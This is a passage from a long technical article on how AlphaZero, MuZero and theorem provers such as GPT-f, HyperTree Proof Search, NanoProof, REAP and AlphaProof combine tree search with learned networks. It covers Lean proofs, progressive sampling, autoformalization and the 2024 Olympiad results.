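If the network then copied the search perfectly and the values stayed the same, a second search would give A about 98% of the visits. The search improves the policy only where it finds a difference in value. When all the moves have the same value, the visits follow the priors and the network has nothing new to learn about the policy.

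An untrained network's values are noise, so at first the only reliable information comes from the results of finished games, which the rules determine. A search that starts a move or two from checkmate can find it, and the network learns to recognize such positions. Searches that start a little earlier can then use what the network has learned. Knowledge spreads backward from the end of the game, much as it did in the table for Nim, except that here it is approximate.

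### When the loop stalls or goes wrong

The guarantee depends on the search's values being right. If they are wrong, the search can move the policy toward worse moves, and the network will copy the mistake. Game results provide a check, because a network that overvalues a type of position will keep losing from it. But the program is playing against itself, so a bad plan will look good if neither side ever finds the refutation.

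In self-play, each new version can also learn to beat the last while forgetting how to beat earlier ones, a problem that earlier research had led people to expect. Silver and colleagues did not see this problem in AlphaGo Zero, and the 2018 AlphaZero paper reports similar performance in every independent training run. Anthony and colleagues suggest that this is because the search considers several replies to each move, so a plan has to work against more than the current opponent's preferred reply.

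A search that is too short is a poor teacher. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* gives three reasons:

- If the search discovers a strong move late, it may end before the move has collected many visits.
- A handful of visits can only express coarse probabilities. With five simulations, every share is a multiple of 20%.
- Moves that the search never tried get a share of zero, so training lowers their probabilities even though the search learned nothing about them.

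The paper's experiments used a small version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, on the Atari video game Ms. Pac-Man. Replacing the visit shares with the exact solution to the optimization problem helped a lot at 5 simulations per move, mostly because it gave the network a better target to copy. With about 24 or more simulations per move, the two versions performed similarly.

Learning can still work with short searches, though. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained the full MuZero on the same game with only 6 simulations per move, too few to try every possible action. To their surprise, it still learned to play well, but it did much better with more simulations.

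The network can also fail to copy the search accurately, perhaps because it is too small or has seen too few examples. Anthony and colleagues describe this as one of two limits on the speed of learning. The other is how much better the search plays than the network, since the network gains nothing by copying a search that plays no better than it does.

### From random moves to 100–0

AlphaGo Zero began by playing Go at random. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and which groups of stones survive. It later rediscovered standard corner sequences, then came to prefer new ones. It was oddly slow to understand *ladders*, chases that can run across the whole board, although people learn them early.

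After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It won all 100, using 4 tensor processing units against AlphaGo Lee's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues therefore trained an identical network on human games. The human-trained network played better at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours and ended up stronger.

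AlphaZero used the same learning procedure for three games but trained a separate network for each. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### The two matches against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. ChessBase, a chess news site, recalls that many people called the match grossly unfair. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, made the most specific complaints:

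- Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for critical positions, a skill its developers had put a lot of work into.
- Stockfish ran on 64 threads, far more than anyone had tested properly, with only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already searched.
- The version was a year old.

Others objected that Stockfish had no *opening book*, a database of prepared opening moves, and that AlphaZero was running on a "supercomputer".

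Silver and colleagues answered most of this in their 2018 paper with a 1,000-game match. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship, with 32 GB of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches by a large margin against a newer Stockfish, from January 2018, and against one with a strong opening book.

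Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and he was right: the share rose from 72% to 84%. By the standard Elo formula, AlphaZero's lead was about 100 points in the first match and about 50 in the second. The conditions had probably flattered AlphaZero, then, but they hadn't decided the winner. (The comparison is rough, because longer games tend to produce more draws anyway.)

The hardware complaint is harder to settle. AlphaZero used the 5,000 chips only for training and played the match on a single machine, but there is no agreed way to compare its tensor processing units with Stockfish's ordinary processors. The best evidence against the complaint is that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

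### How chess engines combine search and networks now

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers built Leela Chess Zero from the published description, using donated computer time for the self-play games. For a while it was about as strong as Stockfish.

Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, suggested after the 2018 match that the strongest engine would probably combine neural networks with alpha–beta search. Stockfish's developers did so in 2020. Their network supplies only a value, and handcrafted rules still guide which moves the program searches. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor, partly because a chess move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can reuse most of the previous calculation. Stockfish can therefore still search far more positions than Leela.

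Stockfish's current lead over Leela suggests that, in chess, learned evaluation has remained more useful than AlphaZero's search method. Even Stockfish has benefited from self-play, since its developers have trained its networks partly on data from Leela.

### MuZero and the need for rules

AlphaZero teaches itself strategy, but programmers give it the rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognize the end of the game. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a substitute for all three. It has three connected parts:

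1. A *representation function* turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. A *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A *prediction function* takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

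The search works much as before, but the dynamics function takes the place of the rules. To train it, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and the five actions that followed. It runs the dynamics function through those actions and compares its predictions at each step with what happened:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\,l^{r}(u_k, r_k) + l^{v}(z_k, v_k) + l^{p}(\pi_k, p_k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

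The value, policy and regularization terms come from AlphaZero. The new term, $l^r$, compares the predicted reward $r_k$ with the actual reward $u_k$, for games that award points during play.

This formula doesn't require the hidden state to resemble a board. The state can leave out anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values and good moves. The search can include illegal moves deep in its tree, but the network soon learns to give them very low probabilities because they never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

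MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games, where AlphaZero's search would have needed an exact simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues report a median score about 20 times that of human testers.

So a program can plan well without a written set of rules, but MuZero still needed a working game to practise in. The game carried out each move, returned the result, and supplied the list of legal moves at the root of every search. In its main Atari experiments, MuZero learned from 20 billion frames of play. That much practice is easy to arrange in a video game, but much harder where each attempt is slow, expensive or dangerous.

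A learned model can also be wrong in ways that the real rules can't. In Go, MuZero's play kept improving with more search time, up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. It matched AlphaZero searching with the true rules. In Atari games, the benefit of searching levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this was probably because the model was less accurate for Atari, which would limit how much a longer search could help.

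## How a proof becomes a search problem

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which is also a programming language. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users have since built a shared library, mathlib, which contained over two million lines of formalized mathematics by 2025, according to Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user first states it in Lean's notation. This creates a *goal*, which is a statement to prove together with the assumptions available for proving it. The user then enters commands called *tactics*. According to Lean's language reference, a tactic either fails or succeeds with a list of new goals, and proving all the new goals proves the old one. If the list is empty, the tactic has *closed* the goal. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

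Proving a theorem in Lean fits the four-part definition of a search problem. The states are goals, the actions are tactics, Lean computes the result of each tactic, and the search ends when no goals are left. The only new feature is that one tactic can produce several new goals at once.

While the tactics run, Lean assembles a full formal proof, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks it. A bug in a tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message but not a false theorem. This protection only works if a program sends its proofs to the kernel. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a prover that worked through an interface that skipped some of the kernel's checks. The prover found 12 invalid proofs that the interface accepted. Lean also has a tactic called `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal. The prover in *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) filters out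 `sorry` and replays each finished proof from the start for Lean to check.

### A proof in four tactics

The following Lean code proves that "p and q" implies "q and p". The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

| Tactic | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
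| (start) | | p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| `intro h` | assumes p ∧ q and names this assumption h | q ∧ p |
| `constructor` | splits the "and" into its two halves | q, and p |
| `exact h.right` | proves q from the right half of h | p |
| `exact h.left` | proves p from the left half of h | none |

Other proofs would work too. Lean's official tutorial uses an extra tactic to break h into two separate assumptions before splitting the goal. A program looking for a proof also has to deal with tactics that don't help. Here is part of the tree that it might explore:

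```
p ∧ q → q ∧ p
└─ intro h
   └─ q ∧ p                     OR: one of these tactics must work
      ├─ constructor            AND: both goals below need a proof
      │  ├─ q
      │  │  ├─ exact h.left     error (h.left proves p, not q)
      │  │  └─ exact h.right    closed
      │  └─ p
      │     └─ exact h.left     closed
      └─ exfalso
         └─ False               dead end
```

(The tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with "False". This is useful when the assumptions contradict each other, but here they don't.)

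This is an *AND–OR tree*. A goal is an OR node, because one successful tactic is enough. A tactic that leaves several goals creates an AND node, because all of them need a proof. Write $s(g) = 1$ if the tree contains a proof of goal $g$ and $s(g) = 0$ if it doesn't. Then

$$s(g) = \max_{t}\; \min_{g' \in t(g)} s(g')$$

where $t(g)$ is the set of goals that tactic $t$ leaves, and the minimum counts as 1 when $t$ leaves none. The Nim table followed the same pattern, since a position is won if at least one move works against every reply. A finished proof is therefore like a complete winning strategy, with the subgoals in place of the opponent's replies.

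### Splitting a goal, and when this fails

Proofs by induction split in the same way. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, use the example that if $n \le m$, then $n + k \le m + k$ for every whole number $k$. The tactic `induction k` leaves two goals:

- **The base case** is $n + 0 \le m + 0$, which is just the assumption that $n \le m$.
- **The induction step** is to show that if $n + k \le m + k$, then $n + k + 1 \le m + k + 1$. A library theorem lets the prover remove the 1 from both sides, which leaves exactly what the step allows it to assume.

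Working on the two goals separately can save a lot of effort. Suppose two goals each need three more tactics, and the program considers 10 tactics at every step. If it searches for each proof separately, it tries at most 1,000 sequences per goal, or 2,000 in total. If it treats both goals as a single state, there are a million sequences of six tactics. Most tactics also act only on the first goal in the list, so a program that doesn't split the list could spend a long time on three goals before finding that it can't prove the fourth.

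Sometimes, however, two goals share a term that hasn't been chosen yet. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving $2 \le 5$ by finding a number in between. Lean writes the unknown number as `?m`, and the goals become $2 \le\, ?m$ and $?m \le 5$. Each is easy to prove alone, but if one search proves the first by setting `?m` to 6 and another proves the second by setting it to 1, the two results don't combine into a proof.

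Lean calls these placeholders *metavariables*, and goals that share one are *coupled*. A prover has to keep coupled goals together as one state until a tactic fixes the shared term. After a tactic sets `?m` to 3, the goals become $2 \le 3$ and $3 \le 5$, and the prover can work on them separately. Coupling can also help, because working on one goal may reveal the value needed in another. *Nazrin* (2026) gives the example of looking for a number $x$ together with a proof that $x \ge 2$. Applying the rule that every number is at least as large as itself proves the inequality and sets $x$ to 2 in one step.

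### How proving differs from chess

AlphaZero's network picks from a fixed list of chess moves. Tactics can't be listed this way, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, show that this problem arises even in a proof that $3 + 2 = 5$ in Metamath, an older proof language with much smaller steps than Lean's. One way to start is to find an expression equal to both sides. Metamath's library uses $4 + 1$, which is how it defines 5, but 4 doesn't appear in the goal. In a harder theorem, the missing expression might be the main idea of the proof.

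Most recent provers therefore use a language model to write candidate tactics and search only among those. Lample and colleagues point out that if all the candidates fail, the program has learned nothing about where to look instead. *Peano* (2022) instead presents a proof language with a finite set of steps to choose from. A finite set of choices isn't enough on its own, because typing a proof one character at a time also offers one, and an untrained program would have virtually no chance of typing a valid proof that way.

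Proving also has no opponent. In self-play, both sides improve together, so the games stay at a suitable level. A theorem that is too hard for a prover doesn't get easier, and there is no obvious way to turn it into a series of simpler ones. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) argue in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that the main contribution of self-play is this steady supply of suitable problems. In place of self-play, they gave their prover collections of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. The prover solved the easier ones, trained on its own proofs, and went on to harder ones.

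A prover has to prove every subgoal of a proof, whereas AlphaZero can spend little time on an opponent's weak replies because a good opponent won't play them. For example, a proof by induction is incomplete without its base case.

An unfinished proof is also harder to evaluate than an unfinished chess game. A chess game always ends in a result, and a player can often recover from a poor move. In Lean, a legal tactic can leave a goal that is impossible to prove. The Lean tutorial shows a tactic that replaces the 3 in $2 + 3 = 5$ with an arbitrary number $x$. The new goal, $2 + x = 5$ for every $x$, is false, but Lean accepts the step. A prover may then waste much of its time on that branch. If time runs out, the search gives no result, even though the theorem may be true. The number of remaining goals is a poor guide to progress, since four easy goals can be closer to a finished proof than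 one hard goal.

A prover can run one search for the whole theorem without committing to any step along the way. It can return to an early goal after thousands of failures and try a new tactic there, and only the successful branches end up in the proof. AlphaZero, by contrast, has to play a move after each search and can't take it back.

A tactic can be valid without making progress. Rewriting $a + b$ as $b + a$ and then swapping the terms back, for example, restores the original goal. In one training run, Kripner and Straka's prover rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they returned to an earlier goal on the same path. The program also removes redundant tactics from finished proofs, and it shortened 59% of those with more than one tactic. It cut a proof that $x^2 + 49 = (x + 7i)(x - 7i)$ from 30 tactics to 3.

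### One tactic at a time, or the whole proof at once

The search described so far runs each tactic in Lean before choosing the next. A language model can instead write a complete proof and have Lean check it only at the end. It then has to predict what every tactic will do. In the proof of "q and p", it must predict that `constructor` puts q before p, because the proof fails if the last two lines are in the wrong order. A step-by-step prover would get an error from Lean at the first wrong line and could try another tactic there while keeping the earlier steps.

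Step-by-step provers take more work to build because they need a close connection to Lean and training data that shows the goal before each tactic, which people's written proofs leave out. Kripner and Straka wrote software that breaks mathlib's proofs into single steps, but it couldn't produce a verified version of 9.53% of them. Whole-proof generation can use an ordinary language model with little adaptation, and the best whole-proof models now solve nearly all of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems. Kripner and Straka consider it unresolved which approach would do better with equal computing power.

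The boundary between the two isn't sharp, since a single tactic can contain a long argument. Wang and colleagues found that as their step-by-step prover trained on its own successful searches, it used fewer tactics per proof, and each tactic covered more of the proof.

### From Holophrasm to HyperTree Proof Search

*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) adapted the search methods of Go programs to Metamath. One neural network estimated whether a goal was provable, another suggested library theorems to apply, and a third generated any missing expressions. At an OR node, the search followed the step that scored highest on the UCT formula plus an extra term, $\beta v/n$, where $\beta$ is a constant, $v$ is the networks' estimate of how likely the step was, and $n$ is the number of visits to it. The term favours likely steps at first and fades with more visits. Because the possible steps never run out,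 Holophrasm added a new one after roughly every third visit to a goal. At an AND node, it always went to the *least* promising unproved subgoal, because the proof fails if any subgoal does and it is best to find that out early.

Holophrasm proved 388 of 2,720 test theorems, or 14.3%. It could make up to 10,000 passes through the search tree for each theorem, but half of its successes took 17 or fewer, so it tended to find a proof very early or not at all.

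GPT-f, Polu and Sutskever's prover from OpenAI, replaced the three networks with a single language model and used a simpler search. It kept a list of open goals and always worked on the one with the highest score. A goal's score was its estimated probability of being reached, the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tactics leading to it. A goal reached through two successive tactics with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 would score 0.2, so a goal reached through one tactic with a probability of 0.3 would come first. For each goal it chose, GPT-f sampled 32 tactics, discarded the invalid ones, and added the resulting subgoals to the list.

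This rule favours shallow goals, because every extra tactic lowers the score. Polu and Sutskever therefore trained the model to predict whether a goal would be proved, and used this prediction to order the list instead. After two rounds of training, GPT-f proved 47.2% of the validation theorems, compared with 43.2% when they retrained only the policy. Earlier training on general text and mathematics had made a bigger difference, raising the share proved from 31.6% to 42.6%.

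With 32 attempts per theorem, the final version proved 56.2% of held-out theorems, compared with 21.2% for the previous best system. Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of the system's proofs into their library because they were shorter than the existing ones. Polu and Sutskever believe this was the first time a deep learning system had contributed to a formal mathematics library.

HyperTree Proof Search, from Meta, came closer to AlphaZero. It chose tactics with PUCT or a related formula, but after choosing one it continued into *all* of the resulting subgoals at once. Each simulation therefore produced a branching outline of a possible proof instead of a single path. The value of a goal was the estimated probability of proving it, and the program multiplied these probabilities whenever a tactic left several subgoals:

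$$v(g) = \prod_{g' \in t(g)} v(g')$$

Lample and colleagues give an example of an outline that ends in three goals, one already solved and the others worth 0.1 and 0.4. The value of the whole outline is $1 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. Holophrasm, which judges a step by its least promising subgoal, would give 0.1. The two rules differ most when a tactic leaves many subgoals. Ten subgoals worth 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35, but a minimum of 0.9. Multiplying is correct if subgoals succeed or fail independently, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. If similar subgoals tend to succeed or fail together, the product is too low.

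The system proved 72.4% of Metamath's test theorems within 32 attempts, while GPT-f proved 56.2%. A version that Lample and colleagues trained only on human proofs reached 61.2%, so most of the improvement over GPT-f came from training on the system's own searches. On miniF2F's test problems in Lean, the full system solved 41.0%, compared with 36.6% for a later version of GPT-f.

Experiments with Metamath theorems suggest that a prover shouldn't learn from its searches exactly as AlphaZero does. When the policy was trained to favor the same proof steps as the search at every goal the search had visited often, the system proved 51.6% of the validation theorems within eight attempts. When the policy learned only from the shortest proof found for each theorem, the system proved 68.6%. The results were closer on the test theorems, whose statements the system hadn't seen in training, at 54.4%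 and 57.4%.

This kind of training needs a supply of theorems to attempt. Lample and colleagues expected existing collections to be too small in the long run and suggested that programs would have to generate new theorems.

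## How AlphaProof finds proofs

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of searching and learning. The model proposes tactics, Lean runs them, a tree search selects which of the resulting goals to work on next, and the finished proofs become training data for the model.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) outlines AlphaProof, and a paper in *Nature* followed in November 2025. DeepMind hasn't released the code or training data, but two open systems follow the published design. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof at Charles University in Prague, and Wang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, built REAP. Both are far smaller than AlphaProof and may use different settings, but they show in detail how this kind of search works.

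### Six tactics at a time

Tactics can't be listed in advance as chess moves can, so a prover has to sample them. When NanoProof or REAP first reaches a goal, it draws six tactics from its language model. Lean runs them immediately, and the search discards any that cause an error. Each remaining tactic adds a branch to the tree.

NanoProof limits a tactic to 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is enough for a single small step. REAP allows 1,024 tokens, enough for a long argument inside one tactic, but stops any tactic that runs for more than ten seconds. A second network in REAP picks eight library theorems that look relevant to the goal, and the language model takes these as input along with the goal.

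Six samples don't always give six different tactics. In one NanoProof run, 32% of the goals had fewer branches because the model sampled the same tactic more than once. Kripner and Straka therefore capped how many of the six could begin with the same token. With only 16 simulations per theorem, the cap raised the share of validation problems solved by two percentage points.

### Counting the steps that remain

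In chess, the value of a position is the expected result of the game. In NanoProof and REAP, the value of a goal is minus the estimated number of tactics needed to finish its proof. A value of −5 means the proof looks about five steps away. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the same scoring in AlphaProof.

When a tactic splits a goal, the cost is that of the longest branch, not the total of all the branches. The proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" has four tactics, but the last two sit side by side, so its depth is only three:

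| Goal | Tactic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q → q ∧ p | `intro h` | −3 |
| q ∧ p | `constructor` | −2 |
| q | `exact h.right` | −1 |
| p | `exact h.left` | −1 |

This scoring favors proofs that split goals into parts. Suppose one proof of a theorem is a chain of seven tactics, and another starts by splitting the theorem into two parts that take five tactics each. The second proof has 11 tactics but a depth of six, so it scores better. Kripner and Straka want their prover to split goals because it can then search for a proof of each part separately.

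During the search, REAP gives a split goal the value of its hardest unsolved part. If a tactic leaves three goals, one already solved and the others valued at −2 and −9, the split goal is worth −9. Once the prover solves the −9 goal, the value rises to −2. HyperTree Proof Search multiplied the chances of success for all the parts, so many fairly easy subgoals could give a tactic a low value. In REAP, ten subgoals that each seem two steps from a proof are together worth −2, the same as one.

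The scoring gives every tactic a one-point penalty, no matter how much the tactic does. As REAP's tactics came to cover more of each proof during training, the total penalty for a proof could therefore fall without any reduction in the computation behind it.

### One simulation in REAP

A simulation follows roughly the same cycle as in AlphaZero:

1. REAP starts at the theorem and works down the tree. At each goal, it follows the tactic with the highest score. If that tactic left several independent goals, it normally goes into the unsolved one that looks hardest.
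2. When it reaches a goal that it hasn't examined yet, it asks the network for six tactics and a value, and runs the tactics in Lean.
3. It carries the value back up the path, subtracting one for each tactic. If a goal has been closed, it also checks whether this completes the proof of any goals further up.

Unlike HyperTree Proof Search, REAP explores only one of a tactic's subgoals per simulation. It starts with the hardest, for the same reason Holophrasm does.

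The score in the first step is a version of PUCT. Write $k$ for the estimated number of further tactics needed after this one. The score of a tactic that REAP has already explored is then

$$0.99^{k} + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

The second term is AlphaZero's exploration bonus. The first converts the number of steps left after a tactic into a value between 0 and 1. The value is 1 for a tactic that finishes the proof, about 0.90 if ten steps remain, and about 0.61 if fifty remain. When choosing among the subgoals of a split, REAP instead uses one minus a similar power of 0.99, so harder subgoals score higher.

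The prior works differently than in chess. REAP raises the model's probability for each tactic to the power of 1/150, which makes the results nearly equal. A tactic with a thousand times the probability of another gets only about 5% more weight. The model still guides the search through its choice of which tactics to propose. REAP also adds up the weights of repeated proposals, including differently worded tactics that lead to the same goals, so a step that the model proposes four times out of six gets about four times the weight of a step it proposes once.

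### Going back for more tactics

If none of the six tactics is the right one, no amount of searching below them will help. AlphaZero's tree includes even the chess moves it neglects, but AlphaProof's tree leaves out any tactic the model hasn't proposed.

A prover runs a single search for the whole theorem, so thousands of simulations can pass through the same early goal, all limited to the first six ideas.

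AlphaProof's remedy, which both open systems copy, is *progressive sampling*. The more often the search visits a goal, the more tactics it draws there. Let $N$ be the number of visits to a goal and $M$ the number of times the prover has sampled tactics for it. The prover samples again whenever

$$M \le C N^{\alpha}$$

REAP uses $C = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, which gives this schedule:

| Batch of six tactics | Visits needed |
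|---|---|
| 1st | first visit |
| 2nd | 148 |
| 3rd | 468 |
| 4th | 920 |
| 8th | 3,775 |
| 12th | 8,018 |

REAP allows at most 8,192 simulations per search in its main experiments. Every simulation passes through the theorem, so the theorem can receive about a dozen batches of six tactics, or 72 in all. Most goals further down the tree never reach the 148 visits needed for a second batch and keep their original six tactics. Holophrasm, which added a step after roughly every third visit, would have added more than 2,700 steps in the same number of visits and spread its search much more thinly.

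Suppose each sample has a 2% chance of being the tactic that the proof needs. Six samples would include it only 11% of the time, but 72 samples would include it 77% of the time. If the chance is one in ten thousand, 72 samples would include it less than 1% of the time. Progressive sampling can't make up for a chance that low, so training has to raise it.

### A million problems become eighty million

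A prover can't start with random weights, as AlphaZero did, because it would almost never finish a proof and so would have nothing to learn from. According to Chen and Jiang, AlphaProof's network first trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text, then on proof steps people had written for mathlib. NanoProof followed the same stages on a smaller scale, with 10 billion tokens of text and 258,000 steps from mathlib. These systems therefore begin by imitating people, as the original AlphaGo did.

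A prover then needs many problems to practise on. People have written down millions of mathematical problems, but very few of them in Lean. Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean, which is called *autoformalization*. The model turned about a million problems, ranging from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, into about 80 million formal statements. Chen and Jiang and Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) both give that total. That is about 80 statements per problem on average, including variations in wording and logic, according to slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai.

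The translator only had to produce the statements. Any existing solutions to the original problems could not serve as Lean proofs, so AlphaProof had to find its own proofs.

Many of the 80 million translations were presumably wrong, and no one could have checked them all by hand, but AlphaProof could still practise on the wrong ones. Chen and Jiang explain that a bad translation is still a precise mathematical statement, and Lean can check a proof of it as reliably as a proof of the intended one.

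A wrong translation often produces a false statement, which is one reason it helps that AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. (To disprove a statement in Lean is to prove its negation.) Take the claim that $n - 1 < n$ for every whole number $n$. If the translator uses Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, the claim becomes false. Subtraction there never goes below zero, so $0 - 1$ is 0, which is not less than 0. A prover that could only look for proofs would search in vain, while one that also looks for disproofs will find the counterexample $n = 0$ and get some practice at checking extreme cases.

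Other translations are useless. If the translator introduces contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and AlphaProof may learn very little from the proof. Some of its effort goes into problems like this, and some into statements that are far too hard. The translations also took a lot of computation to produce. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof's autoformalization would have taken a single tensor processing unit 100,000 days, compared with 80,000 for its main reinforcement learning.

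### Problems at the edge of ability

Unlike an opponent in self-play, a fixed list of 80 million statements doesn't adjust to the prover's level. The prover learns little from statements it can already prove every time and nothing from statements it never proves.

AlphaProof therefore has a component that selects which problems to attempt. According to Chen and Jiang, it prioritizes problems that AlphaProof hasn't solved or solves only sometimes, and allows more simulations for problems that AlphaProof has failed to solve several times. NanoProof has a simple version, which Kripner and Straka call a *matchmaker*. After a set number of attempts at a theorem, the matchmaker becomes less likely to select it if the prover keeps proving it or has never proved it. It also avoids theorems that the prover can prove with one tactic, because no shorter proof exists.

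REAP, which has no matchmaker of this kind, goes through all of its roughly 25,000 training problems in each of its first four stages of reinforcement learning. The number of simulations doubles with each stage, from 512 to 4,096. A problem that REAP cannot solve in one stage may become solvable in the next, because the network has improved and the search is longer.

### Learning from finished proofs

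The network learns from each proof that the search finds. A finished proof supplies one training example per tactic, consisting of a goal, the tactic that worked, and the number of steps that remained. The four rows of the table for "p and q" are four such examples. REAP trains its network to minimize

$$l = -\log \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \lambda \log p(y \mid s)$$

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the successful tactic $a$ for the goal $s$. The second is small when the network correctly predicts $y$, the remaining cost, which REAP sorts into 32 ranges. Because the constant $\lambda$ is small, falling from 0.3 to 0.05 during training, the network is trained mainly to propose better tactics.

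This differs from AlphaZero's training in two ways. These provers copy only the steps that ended up in a proof, rather than the search's visit counts. A similar approach worked best for Lample and colleagues. Late in its training, REAP also keeps at most the two lowest-cost proofs of each theorem.

The value labels are also less noisy than the results of chess games. In a finished proof, the steps from each goal to the end can be counted exactly, although a shorter proof may exist.

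However, neither NanoProof nor REAP trains its value estimate on the goals it failed to prove. The training data includes many goals that were three or thirty steps from the end of a proof, but no dead ends. The network therefore learns to estimate how long a proof would be *if there is one*, which isn't quite what a search needs when a legal tactic has turned a true goal into a false one. AlphaProof can do better in one respect, because a disproof establishes that a branch is dead.

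NanoProof shows how much of this works with little computing. After 45 hours of reinforcement learning on eight graphics processors, it solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computing, including what it used for translations and for extra training on individual test problems. NanoProof isn't strong enough for Olympiad problems. REAP, which starts from an existing language model, solves 79.9% of miniF2F within 32 attempts.

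### Training for a single problem

After a few weeks of training, AlphaProof did well on most benchmarks drawn from past high-school competitions but still struggled with the hardest problems, according to the news article *DeepMind's latest*. If a search fails, the network learns nothing from it, so the next search starts with the same poor suggestions.

When AlphaProof is stuck on a problem, it uses *test-time reinforcement learning*. It generates many variants of the problem and trains on them, using the same loop of search and learning as before. As it solves easier variants, it gets better at the kind of mathematics the problem requires, and it keeps returning to the original until it finds a proof or runs out of time. Boulay and colleagues put the number of variants in the hundreds of thousands and describe them as simplifications, generalizations and related lemmas. Chen and Jiang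 write that a language model produces them, along with some small automatic changes to the problem's assumptions.

The first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad gives an idea of what such variants could look like. It asks for every real number $\alpha$ such that

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$ for every positive integer $n$, where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. One easier variant would be to show that every even integer works. This is quick, because $\alpha = 2m$ gives a sum of $mn(n+1)$. Another would be to assume that $\alpha$ is an integer and show that it must be even, for which $n = 2$ is enough. A third would be to show that no number strictly between 0 and 1 works. A prover that has solved all three has most of the pieces of a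 full solution, and it has also had practice in handling sums of rounded numbers in Lean.

These variants supply the series of simpler problems, described in the previous section, that a hard theorem doesn't come with. Practice on them also changes the network's weights, which stay fixed during a search. However long a search runs, it samples tactics for a given goal from the same probabilities, so it will almost certainly miss a crucial tactic that has a one in ten thousand chance. If practice on variants raises that chance to 5%, 72 samples will include the tactic about 97% of the time.

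Test-time learning takes 500 chip-days per problem, according to Kripner and Straka, so using it on 160 problems would take as much computing as AlphaProof's entire main training. DeepMind doesn't always consider it worthwhile. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that uses AlphaProof as a tool but leaves test-time learning switched off and uses the computing for a large language model instead.

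Google DeepMind writes in its announcement that AlphaProof trained on variants of the Olympiad problems until it found full solutions, but gives no score for AlphaProof without this test-time learning. It is therefore hard to tell from the Olympiad alone how much the learning contributed.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. It has six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved a fourth in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem.

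The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, graded the solutions by the competition's rules. They gave full marks to all four, for a total of 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof's three solutions included one to the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved.

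AlphaProof missed gold by one point, but it had little chance of earning that point through partial credit. Students can earn a mark or two for making some progress on a problem, whereas AlphaProof's search produces either a complete proof or a tree of unfinished attempts.

The systems also had help and time that the contestants did not:

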